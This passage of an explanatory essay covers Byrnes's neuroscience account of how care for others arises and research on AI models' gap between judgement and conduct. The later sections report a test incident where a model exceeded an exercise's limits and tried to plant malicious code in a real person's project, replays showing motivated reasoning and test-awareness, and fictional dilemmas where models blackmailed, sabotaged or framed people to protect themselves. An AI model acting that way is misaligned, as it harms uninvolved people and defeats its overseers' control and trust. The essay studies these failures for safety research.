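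However, a system trained to score well with a judge may learn whatever raises its score. The models that Zhou and colleagues trained to imitate people picked up tricks that raised their scores from the language model judging them. A judge that does well on burning buildings may also do badly on the strange plans a very capable system could produce, much the same weakness as in Hibbard's recogniser. So Barnett's argument solves the problem of finding a sensible goal, but not the problem of getting a system to pursue it.

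### From unlabelled concepts to feelings

Humans come to care about particular people, so Byrnes uses the brain as a working example. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of an account he first published in 2024, he asks how something the cortex has learned can trigger an innate reaction.

When a six-year-old girl hears that her best friend has broken his arm, her cortex represents the news as a combination of learned patterns, none of which is labeled "friend" or "pain". Byrnes pictures a vast list of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks produce her distress, can't interpret that list. A pattern's location in the cortex wouldn't help them much, because news about a boy she can't stand would involve the same regions. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this kind of puzzle the symbol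 grounding problem, which Asterisk describes as the question of how a thinking system connects its abstract symbols to things in the world.

Byrnes's solution starts with crude inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. He proposes that they all switch on one signal below the cortex, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. The flag provides ground truth, a label that something else can learn from.

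As in Byrnes's earlier sketch of the amygdala, a trained predictor then learns which cortical patterns go with the flag. In a simple version, the predictor adds up a weight for each pattern that is active, compares the total with the flag, and corrects the weight of every active pattern:

change in weight = learning rate × (flag − prediction)

Suppose that as a baby, the girl saw a lamp alone as often as she saw it beside her mother. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2. When mother and lamp first appear together, the flag is 1 and the prediction is 0, so both weights rise to 0.2. When the lamp then appears alone, the flag is 0, and the lamp's weight falls to 0.16. After one more round, the weights are 0.33 for the mother and 0.23 for the lamp. With further rounds, they approach 1 and 0. The predictor has learned to respond to the cortical pattern for her mother, which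 no gene could have specified, without representing anything about what a mother is.

After training, the predictor can switch on the flag by itself. The girl can then react to the thought of her mother even when nobody is in the room to trigger a detector. Byrnes explains fear of spiders the same way, since people get nervous when someone tells them a spider is behind them.

Attention keeps the predictor from learning the wrong things. If the girl was daydreaming about cake when her mother walked in, the predictor might connect the flag with cake. Byrnes thinks the detector prevents this by drawing the cortex's attention to whatever set it off. He also thinks the predictor learns only while she is paying attention to what is in front of her. Otherwise, each time she imagined her absent mother, the detectors would not fire, and the predictor would learn that her mother was not a person.

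One of Byrnes's readers objected that attention is not that selective. If a spider lands on an exercise bike, the reader argued, you look at the bike too, but you don't become afraid of exercise bikes. In the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes conceded that his first reply was wrong. He now thinks you do learn a very slight fear of exercise bikes, usually too weak to notice, which fades as you encounter other bikes without spiders. The same is true of the lamp's weight.

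So far, the girl only reacts to people. To care about her friend's broken arm, she also needs some access to how he feels, and Byrnes thinks she gets it through her own feelings. Her cortex forms a concept of pain from the state of her own body and learns that pain goes with crying. A second predictor learns to connect this concept with the brain's inborn pain signals, but only while she is attending to her own body. When she sees her friend, the flag briefly turns her attention away from her body. His crying can then activate her concept of pain, and the predictor sends a pain signal. Because the flag is on, the hypothalamus and brainstem can treat the pain as his, and the whole process would take a fraction of a second.

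The last step turns the signal into a motive. As a rough formula,

motive = importance × friendliness × how the other person seems to feel

A girl's reaction to a boy's feeling can be modeled as importance × friendliness × feeling. Importance depends on how strongly the encounter arouses her. Friendliness runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and feeling from −1 for pain to 1 for pleasure. When importance is 1, a friend's pain gives 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, so she finds it unpleasant and wants to help. The pain of a boy she can't stand gives 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1, so she enjoys it. She may understand both boys equally well, but she feels compassion for one and spite toward the other because the sign of friendliness differs.

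Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want approval. It responds most strongly when someone looks at the girl or calls to her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She may therefore learn to want people to feel good about her more than she wants them to feel good in general. Engineers who copied the circuit would have to watch for this, because a machine that learned the same preference might flatter people.

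### Which steps have evidence?

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he is very sure of the unlabelled concepts, the inborn detectors and the trained predictors, and fairly comfortable with the parts about attention and other people's feelings. He calls the circuits for particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The evidence is probably strongest for the trained predictors. Animals that repeatedly hear a tone before a shock come to fear the tone, and decades of experiments show that the amygdala is central to this learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre, as we might expect if the brain trains many predictors at once. Circuits in the mouse hypothalamus help control loneliness and mating, so regions below the cortex also affect social behaviour.

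The earlier steps are less certain than Byrnes suggests. Nearly all animals treat their own species differently from other things, and chicks prefer face-like patterns without having seen a face. But nobody has shown that a newborn primate has a face detector below the cortex. If Spelke is right that babies have an inborn system for social beings, some of their concepts come with a kind of label, and the grounding problem is smaller than Byrnes thinks.

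Nobody has found the flag. Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, because cells there are often involved in social behaviour. He suggests finding an inborn face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying those places one by one.

Experiments on rats loosely fit the idea of a compassion circuit. Rats choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and they free trapped rats they are friendly toward. Byrnes admits that simpler explanations could account for this, such as an inborn liking for happy rats' squeaks. He also found no clear evidence that rats make flexible plans to harm rats they dislike, so he allows that rats may have compassion but not spite.

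Another reader suggested that people might have inborn detectors for facial expressions, so the girl would not need her own feelings to read her friend's. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is weak evidence, since voices also convey feelings and blind children reach some social milestones late. In addition, the adult macaque's superior colliculus contains cells that respond quickly to threatening expressions. The brain may well detect a few expressions directly and learn to recognize the rest from experience.

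The account also has to explain why people don't avoid feeling bad about others. The reader pointed out that if the girl's thoughts about her friend are painful, she could stop having them. She could do so by thinking about something else, though not by deciding that he is fine, because her beliefs come mostly from prediction and not from what would be pleasant to believe. Byrnes agrees that people avoid painful thoughts this way, as when someone burns out after years of working with traumatised people. In *Social drives 1*, a 2025 follow-up, he asks why anyone ever does pay attention to a suffering friend. A machine built on the same plan would have the same incentive to think about something else.

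### What a model says and what it does

Nobody has designed a circuit of this kind into language models. Developers train them directly to avoid harming people, but this training does not always affect what they do. One failure occurred in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, though the attempt did no real harm. AISI investigated the failure in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. The test allowed internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

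Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. The model worked from a summary of its earlier progress, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they gave it about four of these and questioned it separately, the model usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16.

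When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This instruction had much more effect than the information the model could report about the victim, which had no visible influence on its conduct.

This resembles the case of the trickster, who knows that he is hurting someone and carries on, except that Mythos 5 often didn't keep an accurate picture of its target in mind. While working on the task, it frequently concluded, for bad reasons, that the target was a simulated character. For example, it pointed to a file for AI coding assistants in the target's project, though many real programmers use such files. When the researchers asked whether the target was real, every clearly bad argument they identified favoured the answer that would let the model continue. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training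 to complete tasks caused it, but they lacked the information about training to check.

In other runs, the models never explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems. Across the models that attacked, between 11 and 57 percent of attacking runs contained any such reasoning. The models may not have cared about harm, or they may not have used what they knew about it. The result for the victim would be the same, but the remedies might differ. A model that fails to think about harm might improve if prompted to, whereas a model that doesn't care would not.

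Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models tested in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

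The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while the other six did so in 8 percent or fewer. Two of those six, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

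Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were better behaved or only more cautious under observation. GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that its tool responses were fabricated. All these tests were cybersecurity exercises, which usually have partly artificial surroundings, so models may find it easier to dismiss a real person there than in other work.

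### Teaching the reasons

Some training carries over from judgement to conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, where a model could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The models that did so weren't simply ignorant of ethics. One noted that its plan might count as blackmail, then went ahead because the stakes were high.

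Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the model's average rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this text, it fell to about 1 percent.

Training on about 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the direct examples. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma, and the model helped them think it through in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 percent.

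The advice also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its behaviour, which is more impressive than a good score on the dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas had reduced bad behaviour on the dilemmas but not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the dilemmas would have thought the problem was solved.

Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

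It is less clear what the training changed. Kutasov and colleagues think the original models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. One model behaved worse when the AI in the test was not named Claude. On this view, the stories and documents worked partly by changing what the model expected an AI to do, as did the extra text in Tice and colleagues' experiment. After such training, models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They may have learned to play a considerate character without fully adopting it as their own.

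That might be enough for most purposes, since a system that reliably acts as a considerate person would is useful whatever produces the behaviour. But the character would have to persist through long, difficult tasks with a strong incentive to finish, and the fictional dilemmas don't test this well. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards if its training encourages that. They also report that Anthropic had used these methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onward. If that includes Mythos 5, the training that taught it to recognise harm when asked was not enough to make it stop and consider harm during a hard task.
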